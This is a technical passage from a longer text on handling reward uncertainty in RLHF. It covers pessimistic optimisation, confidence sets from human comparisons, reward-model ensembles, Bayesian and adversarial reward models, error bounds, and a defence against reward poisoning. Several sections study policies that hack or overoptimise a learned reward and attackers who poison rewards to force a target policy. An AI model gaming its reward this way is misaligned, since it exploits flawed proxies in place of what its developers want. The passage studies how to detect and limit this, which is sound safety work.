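Buckman and colleagues work out the price of this caution for policies learned from a fixed dataset. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the width of the estimated return of policy $\pi$, and suppose the algorithm subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of it, from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (full pessimism). If the widths are valid, the regret is at most

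$$\min_\pi \big[J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi) + (1+\alpha)\,\mu(\pi)\big] + (1-\alpha)\max_\pi \mu(\pi).$$

The last term depends on the most uncertain policy, and full pessimism removes that term. But it also counts a good policy's width twice, because the algorithm subtracts $\mu$ from an estimate that may already be too low by $\mu$. For the four actions, the bound falls from 7.2 without pessimism to 0.4 with full pessimism.

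Buckman and colleagues write that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the extremes. The bound alone doesn't support this, since it is never higher at $\alpha = 1$ than at any smaller value. A smaller $\alpha$ makes sense when the widths are too large, as cautious statistical estimates often are.

They contrast this approach with "proximal" methods, which subtract a penalty for leaving the policy that produced the data, much as a KL penalty does. Proximal methods are a special case with a crude width that depends only on the distance from that policy. After a million comparisons between answers from the base policy, D would have appeared about 20,000 times and its true value would be fairly clear, so a well-estimated width would have shrunk. A fixed proximal penalty would still penalise D for being rare, and such a method may not find the best policy even with unlimited data.

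When a dataset contains a few expert demonstrations and a large amount of random behaviour, an imitator copies the mixture and gets worse as the random share grows. An algorithm with proper confidence widths continues to behave much like the expert, because extra random data don't increase the uncertainty about the expert's behaviour.

### Confidence sets from human comparisons

For rewards learned from human comparisons, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive such widths from the data. They assume that the reward is linear in a known list of $d$ features,

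$$R_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a).$$

For a language model, the features $\phi$ can be the activations of its last layer. Only the weight vector $\theta$ is unknown, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the recorded choices gives its maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$.

How well the data determine $\theta$ depends on which answers people compared. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers in comparison $i$, and let

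$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top .$$

This matrix is large in directions in which the compared answers often differed. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights lie in the set

$$\Big\{\theta : (\theta - \hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta) \le f^2\Big\}, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

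Here $B$ is an upper bound on the length of $\theta$, $C$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the set bounded in directions that no comparison tested. The set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, and it is wider in directions with fewer relevant comparisons.

The proof compares the slope of the log-likelihood at the true weights with its curvature. The slope comes only from noise in people's choices, and its size shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. The curvature is at least $\gamma\Sigma$, so the estimate can't be far from the true weights without fitting the data noticeably worse. The factor $\gamma$ is small when rewards can differ a lot, because people then choose the better answer almost every time and each choice gives little information about the size of the difference.

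The pessimistic policy maximises its lowest return over the ellipsoid. Let $z$ be the policy's average feature vector minus a reference vector $v$. The minimum of a linear function over an ellipsoid has a closed form, which gives

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top z - f\sqrt{z^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}z}.$$

The square root measures how poorly the data cover the policy. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the regret is at most $2f$ times the square root evaluated at the best policy $\pi^*$. As in the bound with full pessimism, the coverage of other policies doesn't matter. The result also holds with any good policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the data need to cover only one good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

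### Where plain maximisation fails

A small example by Zhu and colleagues shows how the two approaches differ. Four answers, labelled W, X, Y and Z here, have two relevant features with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| X | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

People compare W with X $n-1$ times and X with Y once. There is about a 27% chance that the single comparison of X with Y favours X, the worse answer. The maximum-likelihood estimate then gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy that maximises the estimated reward picks W or X, with a regret of at least 1. More comparisons of W with X can't correct this, so the expected regret stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes.

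With Y as the reference, the pessimistic policy avoids W and X because their value depends on the first feature, which only one comparison measures. It can rely on the estimate for Z, which never appears in the data, because Z differs from Y only in the second feature, and every comparison of W with X measures that feature. Coverage in this theory is therefore a property of features, so a finite dataset can provide information about answers that aren't in it. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that reward is linear in those features.

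The reference vector $v$ matters because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. An answer's own reward may be completely uncertain even when its advantage over another answer is well known, and subtracting $v$ removes this irrelevant uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. They also note that subtracting a constant vector doesn't change the resulting policy.

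That remark is true of plain maximisation but not of the pessimistic policy, because the penalty depends on $v$. In their example, the most common vector belongs to X, which appears in every comparison. With X as the reference, the policy chooses Y or Z only if there is proof that it beats X, which a single judgement can't provide. The cautious choice therefore remains W or X, with a loss of about 1. Choosing $v$ amounts to choosing the baseline in the baseline rule, and a policy can easily do no worse than a bad baseline.

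### The link to chi-squared divergence

The base policy is a natural reference, and it leads back to a familiar quantity. Take a single prompt, give each answer its own weight, and let people compare pairs drawn independently from the base policy $\pi_0$. With many comparisons, $\Sigma$ approaches $2(\mathrm{diag}(\pi_0) - \pi_0\pi_0^\top)$. For $z = \pi - \pi_0$ and $\lambda = 0$, the coverage term becomes

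$$\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z} = \sqrt{\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a))^2}{2\,\pi_0(a)}} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2}}.$$

(The inverse is taken over vectors that sum to zero, as $z$ does.) So the confidence set for comparison data penalises the square root of the chi-squared divergence, the same measure of movement used with a mean squared error.

For the original four actions, the ellipsoid around the proxy contains the true reward once its radius $f$ reaches 0.985. At that radius, the lower bound on the change relative to the base policy is −0.27 for always taking C, −0.68 for B, −1.68 for A and −2.76 for D. C has the best bound of these single-action policies, and its actual gain is 1.24. D's actual change equals its lower bound. A mixed policy of 48% B, 46% C and 6% D does slightly better than C on this measure, with a guaranteed gain of about 0.16. If the developer wrongly believed that the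 radius was below about 0.54, D would look like the best single-action policy.

### From linear rewards to language models

The theoretical radius is far too large to use directly. If true rewards lie between −2.5 and 2.5, the curvature argument gives $1/\gamma \approx 150$. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. With that many features and 100,000 comparisons, the radius is about 30 times the unspecified constant $C$, compared with 0.985 in the example above. A developer can use the theory to identify which answers deserve a larger penalty, but must set the overall size of the penalty some other way.

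The analysis also assumes fixed features, but developers normally train the whole reward model. For rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, Zhu and colleagues' error bound has an extra term that doesn't vanish as data accumulate. They say that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly for neural networks. They present the KL penalty of ordinary RLHF as one rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover.

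The problem of high dimension gets worse if the reward model also has to represent differences between people. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let the reward depend on both the user's characteristics and the answer. With 20 user characteristics and 4,096 answer features, the model needs 81,920 weights, one for each combination. They assume that a few underlying factors explain most of the interaction between user characteristics and answer features. With three factors, the number of free parameters falls to about 12,300, and the main term of the regret bound falls by a factor of about 2.6.

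Lee and colleagues' algorithm first estimates the factors, then builds a confidence set in the reduced space that also allows for errors in those estimates. They report lower regret than both plain maximisation and the earlier pessimistic policy, on simulated data and on a benchmark of personal preferences. Modelling users this way also addresses the bias that comes from assuming that all annotators want the same thing, which wider confidence sets can't correct.

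### Ensembles and three ways to combine them

An ensemble replaces the theoretical width with a measured one. The developer trains several reward models and treats their disagreement about an answer as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn $k$ scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ into one reward:

$$\text{mean: } \bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i R_i, \qquad \text{variance-penalised: } \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2 .$$

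Suppose five reward models score C at 2.3, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.7, and D at 11, 7, 5, 3 and −1. C has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while D has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.

| Rule | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 5 |
| Worst case | 1.7 | −1 |
| Variance-penalised, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 1.99 | 1 |

The mean still selects D. Averaging cancels part of the members' independent noise, but one very high score can still rank an answer first. The other two rules select C. None of the three rules gives D its true reward of −2, since even the lowest of the five scores is too high.

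The worst-case rule gives a valid lower bound if, for every answer, at least one member doesn't overestimate its reward. That member can differ from answer to answer, so the rule is more cautious than choosing the policy with the best return under the least favourable member. In the earlier example, one function gives the two answers rewards of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. The minimum for each answer is 0, so the rule no longer favours the even mix.

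The members of an ensemble also need a common zero point, for the same reason as the reward functions under the maximin rule. If one member's scores were all 10 higher, its score would rarely be the lowest, and the variance between members would change by different amounts for different answers. As before, setting each member's average score for the base policy to zero solves this.

### What ensembles achieved

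Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judgement. They trained the five reward models in each ensemble on the same data, with 46,000 prompts, but used different random seeds. The seeds changed only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. To imitate disagreement among annotators, they also ran versions with 25% of the preference labels wrong.

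With best-of-n sampling and reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model when labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. The gold reward did not decline under the worst-case and variance-penalised rules up to 12,500 samples per prompt, but it did under the mean rule with noisy labels, as the example would suggest.

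In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which significantly lowered the gold reward. Ensembles still helped when the reward models and datasets were larger.

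In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) reached the more guarded conclusion that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They found that a policy optimised against one reward model often failed to improve its score under another model trained on the same data. Ensembles reduced this problem, but several kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member of the ensemble made similar errors.

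Each member's error is the sum of a part that all members share and a part of its own. Averaging five members cuts the variance of the independent part to a fifth but does not change the shared part. The spread between members reflects only the independent part. If a mislabelled comparison leads all five models to score D between 4.6 and 5.4, the small spread indicates high confidence in a score that is wrong by 7. The members in Coste and colleagues' experiment all learned from the same labels, so a wrong label affected all of them.

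Ensemble members share fewer errors when they are more varied. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from ensembles whose reward models had different pretraining seeds than from ensembles whose reward models differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But separate pretraining takes much more compute, and it does not remove errors that come from the preference data.

The two papers conflict less than their summaries suggest. Coste and colleagues measured whether an overall gold score declined, while Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific unwanted behaviours, which can persist even when the average score does not fall. Later evidence is less favourable to ensembles. In the 2026 language-model comparison by Wang and colleagues, both ensembles did worse than ordinary GRPO with one reward model, although none of the methods used the KL penalty that Coste and colleagues found necessary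 with PPO.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that the memory and computing time each member needs have also held ensembles back. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less of both. Members can share one network and differ only in their final linear layers, or in small sets of added weights (LoRA). In one comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than those that differ only in their final layers. Averaging the members' weights into a single model also improves reliability on unfamiliar answers, but it leaves no disagreement to measure.

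### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues presented their rules as heuristics and left $\lambda$ to be tuned. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one expression. They treat the reward of an answer as a random quantity with distribution $p$, which might come from an ensemble. An adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays $b$ for each nat of KL divergence between them. The answer's effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

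$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -b\ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big].$$

The second equality follows from the identity used earlier for KL penalties, with $f = -r/b$ and $p$ in the role of the base policy. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward value by $e^{-r/b}$ and rescales, so low values gain weight. Expanding the logarithm gives

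$$\tilde r = \text{mean} - \frac{\text{variance}}{2b} + \frac{\text{third central moment}}{6b^2} - \cdots$$

For a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero, so the effective reward is the variance-penalised rule with $\lambda = 1/(2b)$. The effective reward approaches the mean as $b$ grows, because the adversary has less influence, and as $b$ shrinks to zero it approaches the lowest value in the ensemble, which is the worst-case rule.

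Hahami and colleagues set $b$ equal to the policy's KL penalty coefficient. With $b = 2$, D's effective reward is $5 - 16/4 = 1$ and C's is $2 - 0.04/4 = 1.99$. If the scores of A and B are certain, the KL-penalised policy gives D a probability of 1.0% instead of 7.2%, and the true return rises from 0.85 to 1.04.

The correction improves the true return more when the penalty is weaker. At $b = 1$, the true return is 1.34 with the correction and 0.21 without it. A smaller $b$ constrains the policy less, but it also increases the deduction for uncertainty, which grows faster than the incentive to pursue a high mean. In this example, D's probability is at most 2% for every value of $b$. That protection depends entirely on the standard deviation of 4. If it were 0.4, the correction would be a hundred times smaller.

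The sign of the correction depends on how one interprets the KL penalty. Under a Bayesian interpretation, with the exponential of the reward as evidence, averaging over an uncertain reward gives $b \ln \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/b}]$, which is approximately the mean *plus* variance$/(2b)$, so D would score 9. Both interpretations lead to the same policy when the reward is known, but they imply opposite attitudes to risk when it is uncertain, so a developer who wants caution has to choose the adversarial one.

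### How far the default can be trusted

Hahami and colleagues use the same coefficient for the adversary that alters an answer's reward distribution and for the penalty that restrains the policy. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since the two serve different purposes and could have separate coefficients. They offer variance$/(2b)$ as the default for small ensembles. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

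The default causes trouble when $b$ is small. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula sets $\lambda$ at 50. In their best-of-n tests, which have no KL weight, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 worked best. Hahami and colleagues note that for such small $b$ the approximation can fall below every member's score. At $b = 0.01$, for example, C's effective reward would be $2 - 0.04/0.02 = 0$, below B's reward of 1, although no member scored C below 1.7. The exact logarithmic expression avoids this. With five members, it is never more than $b\ln 5$ (0.016 here) above the lowest score, so it is almost the same as the worst-case rule.

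The two versions can still disagree at larger $b$. For D's five scores and $b = 2$, the exact value is 1.84, while the approximation gives 1. The exact version is sensitive to a single low score and tends to be too high when the ensemble is small. The approximation needs only a variance, but an estimate from five members typically has a relative error of about 71%. An underestimate of that size would raise D's effective reward from 1 to about 3.8, well above C's. An ensemble of five can therefore miss a dangerous answer by chance, even if its members share no errors.

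### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model produces a distribution over rewards without training several networks. The simplest version keeps the network's features fixed and puts a probability distribution over the weights of the last layer. If that distribution is normal with covariance matrix $S$, the reward of an answer with features $\phi$ has variance $\phi^\top S\,\phi$. This has the same form as the coverage term in Zhu and colleagues' penalty, so it is large for answers whose features the comparisons rarely tested. Hahami and colleagues favour this design because the normal formula then applies exactly, and each answer takes one pass through the network and one matrix multiplication.

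Other reward models predict a whole distribution of rewards. According to their review, Dorka (2024) trained a reward model by quantile regression, which estimates chosen percentiles of the reward, and optimised the policy against the lower percentiles. Lower percentiles suit heavy-tailed uncertainty, which makes the exponential formula unstable.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, aim at errors that an ensemble's members would share, such as a preference for length or a certain style. They argue that ordinary reward models mix many properties of an answer in dense features, which makes such shortcuts easy to learn. Their model, BNRM, writes the reward as

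$$R(x,y) = \sum_j \theta_j(x,y)\,\Phi_j ,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the strength of factor $j$ in answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\Phi_j$ is the importance of that factor across all answers. Both are random and can't be negative. Their prior distributions favour values near zero, so each answer activates few factors and few factors matter overall. The randomness in $\theta$ represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and the randomness in $\Phi$ represents the model's ignorance of which factors count.

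Training fits the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons and penalises departures from the priors. A factor that improves the predictions only slightly therefore tends to disappear, which should suppress accidental correlations. Duan and colleagues report that BNRM substantially reduces overoptimisation and is more robust than strong alternatives when the data change.

A sparse model can still reward answers for bad reasons. If annotators consistently choose longer answers, length predicts their choices well, so the model is likely to keep it. A distribution also doesn't make a policy cautious by itself. If the developer passes only the average reward to the policy, the result is the mean rule. Uncertainty affects the policy only if something like the effective reward converts it into a deduction.

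### Training the reward model as an adversary

One can also look for the worst plausible reward function directly. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic policy maximises the minimum return over all weights that fit the data well. With a neural network there is no closed form for the minimum, but training can approximate it by solving

$$\max_\pi \min_{R}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mathbb{E}_0[R] + c\,L(R),$$

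where $L(R)$ measures how badly the reward function $R$ predicts the recorded comparisons and $c$ sets the weight on fitting them. The reward model tries to lower the score of the current policy relative to the base policy. If many comparisons support an answer's score, lowering it makes the predictions worse and $L$ rises. If few do, the score can fall at almost no cost. The policy then trains against the lowered scores, and the two steps alternate.

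Zhu and colleagues mention Adversarially Trained Actor Critic, an earlier algorithm of this type, as one possible approximation for neural networks. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Xu and others that fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic, so its scores are already pessimistic when policy training begins.

The adversarial approach has an advantage over an ensemble of five because it searches for a plausible reward function under which the current policy does badly, while the ensemble contains only the functions its random seeds produced. For D, whose score rests on one or two comparisons, the search could go well below −1. But it outputs only a lowered score, without a separate estimate of the uncertainty, so a developer can't check it against held-out judgements as they could a predicted variance. It also loses the linear theory's guarantee if gradient descent misses the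 true minimum, and stopping the search early leaves the score too high.

The search also fails when annotators make systematic mistakes. A reward function that fits biased comparisons must reproduce the bias, so the term $L(R)$, which keeps the adversary's reward function plausible, also prevents the adversary from lowering the reward for what annotators wrongly prefer.

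## Obtaining the error bound, and what happens when it is wrong

Every method so far takes a bound as input, such as a largest error, a mean error, an angle or the radius of a confidence set. A developer can derive one from statistical theory, fresh human judgements, direct evaluation of trained policies, or a model of how the error arose. These sources bound different measures of error, so the available source limits which optimisation methods have a guarantee.

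### Theory and held-out judgements

Statistical theory for a learning method, such as that behind Zhu and colleagues' confidence set, bounds the average error over the data. The bound extends to other answers only under assumptions such as a linear reward, and its constants are too loose for a language model.

A developer can avoid those constants by testing the proxy on held-out judgements. The developer draws new answers from the base policy, asks people to compare them, and checks the proxy's predictions against those comparisons. This can estimate an average error under the base policy, but it can't bound the largest error or the unweighted angle between the rewards.

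Comparisons also give little information about the size of large reward differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the worse of two answers about once in 150 comparisons if the rewards differ by 5 and about once in 3,000 if they differ by 8. Telling these gaps apart therefore takes hundreds of comparisons of similar pairs.

Rare faults are a more serious problem. In the four-action example, the proxy overestimates action D by 7, and the base policy takes D 1% of the time. The probability that 100 draws contain no D is

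$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing D at least once, and about three million to have the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million answers.

Suppose a developer draws 100 actions, none of them D, and learns the true reward of each. The average error in the sample is zero, and using zero as the bound would lead the developer to choose D. A more careful developer would calculate that if faulty actions had a total probability above 2.95%, the chance of drawing at least one would have been more than 95%. If no error exceeds 7, the 95% upper limit on the mean error is $0.0295 \times 7 \approx 0.21$. The quantilizer with the best guarantee under this limit has $q = 0.2$, the same as under the correct bound of 0.07. Its guaranteed return is 1.12 and its true return is 1.80.

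So a test that never samples D can still lead to the right policy. But the figure of 7 had to come from a source other than the test, because no number of harmless draws limits how bad an unseen action could be.

### Evaluating the trained policy

A developer who can measure the true reward, even at great expense, can evaluate the policies that training produces. This bounds the error in one policy's return, with no assumption about density ratios or about the data behind the proxy. If true rewards span a range of width $B$, the average of $n$ independent measurements is within

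$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the policy's true return with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100 actions, a range of 4 and 95% confidence, that is 0.54.

Optimisation makes the faults it exploits easier to find. If the new policy takes D half the time, five draws will miss D only 3% of the time. The quantilizer takes D 5% of the time, so a 95% chance of seeing it requires 59 draws. That is about a fifth of the number needed under the base policy, because the density ratio is 5.

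The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so evaluating several policies also bounds the error for any mixture of them. Further training can produce a policy that is not such a mixture, and the evaluations do not bound the error for that policy.

When a test is repeated, each round needs a higher confidence level. If each of 20 independent rounds yields a bound that holds with 95% probability, the chance that all 20 hold is only 36%. Requiring 99.75% in each round keeps that chance at 95% or more.

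### Modelling how the error arose

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a hand-written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted. Designers usually check that a reward works in the environments they have in mind. The model therefore assumes that a designer who wants $R$ is more likely to write $\tilde R$ if optimising $\tilde R$ gives a high return under $R$ in those training environments:

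$$P(\tilde R \mid R) \propto \exp\big(J_R(\pi_{\tilde R})\big).$$

Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true reward. Suppose a robot's training environments contain grass and gravel but no lava. The reward for lava then has no effect on any return in training, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava's true reward, and the distribution over that reward stays as wide as the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the distribution to plan risk-averse behaviour, which would keep the robot off the lava.

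This approach covers situations that would not appear in any held-out test under the base policy. It fails if the designer never checked the reward properly, because the distribution can then be narrow around the wrong values. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by asking designers for a separate reward function for each of several environments and treating each function as an observation of the same true reward.

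### Errors that more data do not remove

The difference between a learned reward and the true one has two parts. Sampling error comes from having finitely many noisy judgements, and typically shrinks tenfold when the data grow a hundredfold. Misspecification error comes from a mismatch between the learning method's assumptions and how people produce the data, and more data does not remove it.

Suppose D is a persuasive but wrong answer, and annotators judge it as if it were worth 5. With enough comparisons, the reward model will score D very close to 5, with a narrow confidence interval. Held-out judgements from the same annotators will confirm the score. The members of an ensemble will agree too, since they all learn the same error from the same labels. To discover the error, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive D is, such as a check of whether its claims are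 true.

Some wrong assumptions do less damage. Suppose people choose between two answers with probability $\sigma(\beta(r_1 - r_2))$, but the learner assumes that $\beta = 1$. The learned reward then approaches $\beta$ times the true one, which ranks all policies correctly. The change of scale can still matter during optimisation. If $\beta = 3$, a KL penalty of weight 3 restrains the policy only as much as a penalty of weight 1 would under the true reward, and in the four-action example this lowers the true return from 0.86 to 0.21. If $\beta$ differs between kinds of answer, the learned reward can also rank policies incorrectly.

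### How sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two difficulties with inferring a reward from behaviour. Several reward functions may explain the same behaviour, which makes the uncertainty set larger. The model of how behaviour depends on reward may also be wrong, and then the set may not contain the true reward.

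Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before the inferred reward is far from the true one, with distance measured by a STARC metric from 0 to 1. They consider three standard models: people act optimally, they choose actions with higher long-run value more often (Boltzmann rationality), or they maximise return plus a bonus for randomness. A mistake about how random people are is harmless in the last two models because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward, but the other results are much less favourable.

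Small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. If two options differ in true reward by 0.01, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 50.25% of the time. If the recorded frequency is 49.75%, the inferred preference is reversed and the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model guarantees a distance below 1 under such errors, however small.

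Another concerns the discount factor. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.98 and the algorithm assumes 0.99. Add a reward of 990 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 at the next step. At 0.99, the penalty is discounted to 990 and cancels the reward, so the addition doesn't change the predicted behaviour and the algorithm can't rule it out. At 0.98, the penalty is discounted to 980, so entering the room gains 10, which may be enough to reverse the person's real preference. This is potential shaping with the wrong discount factor, and the reward and penalty can be scaled up without limit. Skalse and Abate prove that any mismatch in the discount factor, however slight, rules out a guarantee of less than 0.5.

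The same limit applies to errors about the environment. A reward of 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails averages zero for a fair coin, but 20 if heads comes up 51% of the time. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but on their scale it is an angle of 60 degrees. That angle is still large enough to stop steepest ascent after the first leg in the four-action example.

These are worst cases over all reward functions, and some of them are avoidable. The first example involves a person who is almost indifferent, so a developer who knows that the person's preferences are neither negligible nor extreme can rule it out. The other two need large rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of the negative results, as long as the set still contains the true reward. They also cite experiments by Chan and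 others (2021) in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors.

Learning the behavioural model together with the reward does not solve the problem. A person who maximises $R$ behaves the same as one who minimises $-R$, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which description is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to identify the right one either.

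### When the bound is false

Early stopping can provide no protection if the developer understates the angle. In the four-action example, the true angle is 129.2 degrees and steepest ascent starts from the uniform policy. The rule permits each leg of the path only if the assumed angle is no larger than a certain value.

| Assumed angle | Where the rule stops | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 90° or more | Uniform policy | 0.25 |
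| 60° | After the first leg | −0.63 |
| 45° | After the second leg | −1.20 |
| 30° | Always D | −2.00 |

The last row shows the policy that naive optimisation would produce. The error bound is the only part of the rule that limits how far the policy moves, so if the bound is wrong, the whole guarantee fails.

A quantilizer's guarantee weakens in proportion to the mistake. If the mean overestimate is $\epsilon'$ instead of the assumed $\epsilon$, the true return can fall short of the guaranteed one by at most

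$$\frac{\epsilon' - \epsilon}{q}.$$

The cap doesn't depend on the error bound, so the expected cost is still at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. However, this limit gives little protection if the false bound led the developer to choose a very small $q$.

Similar formulas apply to other methods. With a bound on the root mean squared error, the shortfall is at most $(\epsilon' - \epsilon)\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. With a KL penalty of weight $b$, understating the exponential average by a factor of $k$ overstates the guarantee by $b\ln k$. This grows only logarithmically in $k$, but a single rare action can make $k$ very large. When the developer lowers each reward by its own width, the shortfall is the average amount by which the widths are too small, taken over the policy's actions. Optimisation favours actions whose widths are too small, and without a cap the policy may take one of them every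 time.

### Reward poisoning, an error with known structure

A developer may know how an error arose without knowing its size. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies an attacker who alters the rewards so that an agent adopts a target policy. The attacker makes the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that puts the target ahead of every other deterministic policy by at least a margin $m$. The change can be any size, but because it is never larger than necessary, the altered rewards contain information about the original ones.

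Suppose the attacker wants the agent to take D and uses a margin of 1.

| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 1 |

An agent without a defence takes D and earns −2. Banihashem and colleagues show that the attack can have involved only rivals exactly $m$ behind the target, because lowering a rival any further would be wasted effort. They only need to consider rivals that differ from the target in a single state. The possible true rewards are therefore

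$$R = \tilde R + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(\eta^{i} - \eta^{\text{target}}\big), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,$$

where $i$ runs over the rivals exactly $m$ behind and $\eta$ denotes occupancy measures. Undoing the attack means moving unknown amounts of reward from the target's behaviour to these rivals' behaviour. In the example, the amounts are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

These amounts have no upper limit, so a policy has a finite worst case only if $\eta^\pi \cdot (\eta^i - \eta^{\text{target}}) \ge 0$ for every such rival. The maximin policy has the highest poisoned return among the policies that meet these conditions, and a linear program finds it. The maximin policy's true return is at least its poisoned return. In the example, the conditions require the policy to take each of A, B and C at least as often as D. The best such policy takes each action with a probability of 25%, and its guaranteed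 and true returns are both 0.25.

Banihashem and colleagues also bound the defended policy's regret relative to the best policy. Actions don't affect the next state in this example, and in that case their formula gives an upper bound of 2.25. The actual regret is 1.75, compared with 4 without the defence. In some other environments, the defended policy's regret can exceed the target policy's by any amount, even though the defended policy has a better worst-case return.

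The developer usually doesn't know $m$ and has to assume an upper limit on it. If the limit is at least the true margin and an attack took place, the defence produces the same policy as if $m$ were known, because the smallest gap in the poisoned rewards reveals the margin. If the limit is too low, such as 0.9 in the example, the only reward function consistent with it is the poisoned one. The defence then returns the attacker's target policy, which earns −2.

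A high limit can reduce the agent's reward when there was no attack. If the rewards really were 0, 0, 0 and 1, always taking D would earn 1, but the defended agent would still mix all four actions and earn 0.25, because it can't tell whether an attacker created the gap of 1. An attacker who knows the developer's limit can also choose a larger margin. In the example, raising $m$ from 1 to 2 increases the size of the change only from about 3.7 to 4.6.

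In simulations with 9 and 18 states, the defence clearly improved on the target policy whenever the assumed limit was high enough. It was less reliable when noise altered the rewards after the attack, because noise breaks the exact ties that identify the rivals. If noise changed the poisoned rewards of A, B and C to 0.02, 0 and −0.05, the defence would identify only A, mix A and D equally, and earn −1 instead of the calculated 0.51. A looser test for ties helps when there is noise, but without noise it can include rivals that the attack did not affect.

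### Collecting feedback during optimisation

A developer can also reduce the uncertainty while optimising. With Regan and Boutilier's method, the developer asks only about rewards that affect the worst-case regret. Suppose the developer knows that C is worth between 1.8 and 2.2, that D is worth between −2 and 12, and that A and B are worth less than C. The developer asks whether D is worth more than 5, then whether it is worth more than 1.5, and both answers are no. C is now certainly the best action, although the interval for D is still 3.5 wide.

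Large systems need to find the relevant questions automatically. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, address this for agents that train in a learned simulator and exploit its mistakes. The usual bound, the average error times the largest density ratio, is useless if the data miss a region that the policy visits. They therefore train a second policy whose reward is the simulator's local error. This policy learns to reach situations where the simulator is wrong, and the developer collects real data there and trains the simulator on it.

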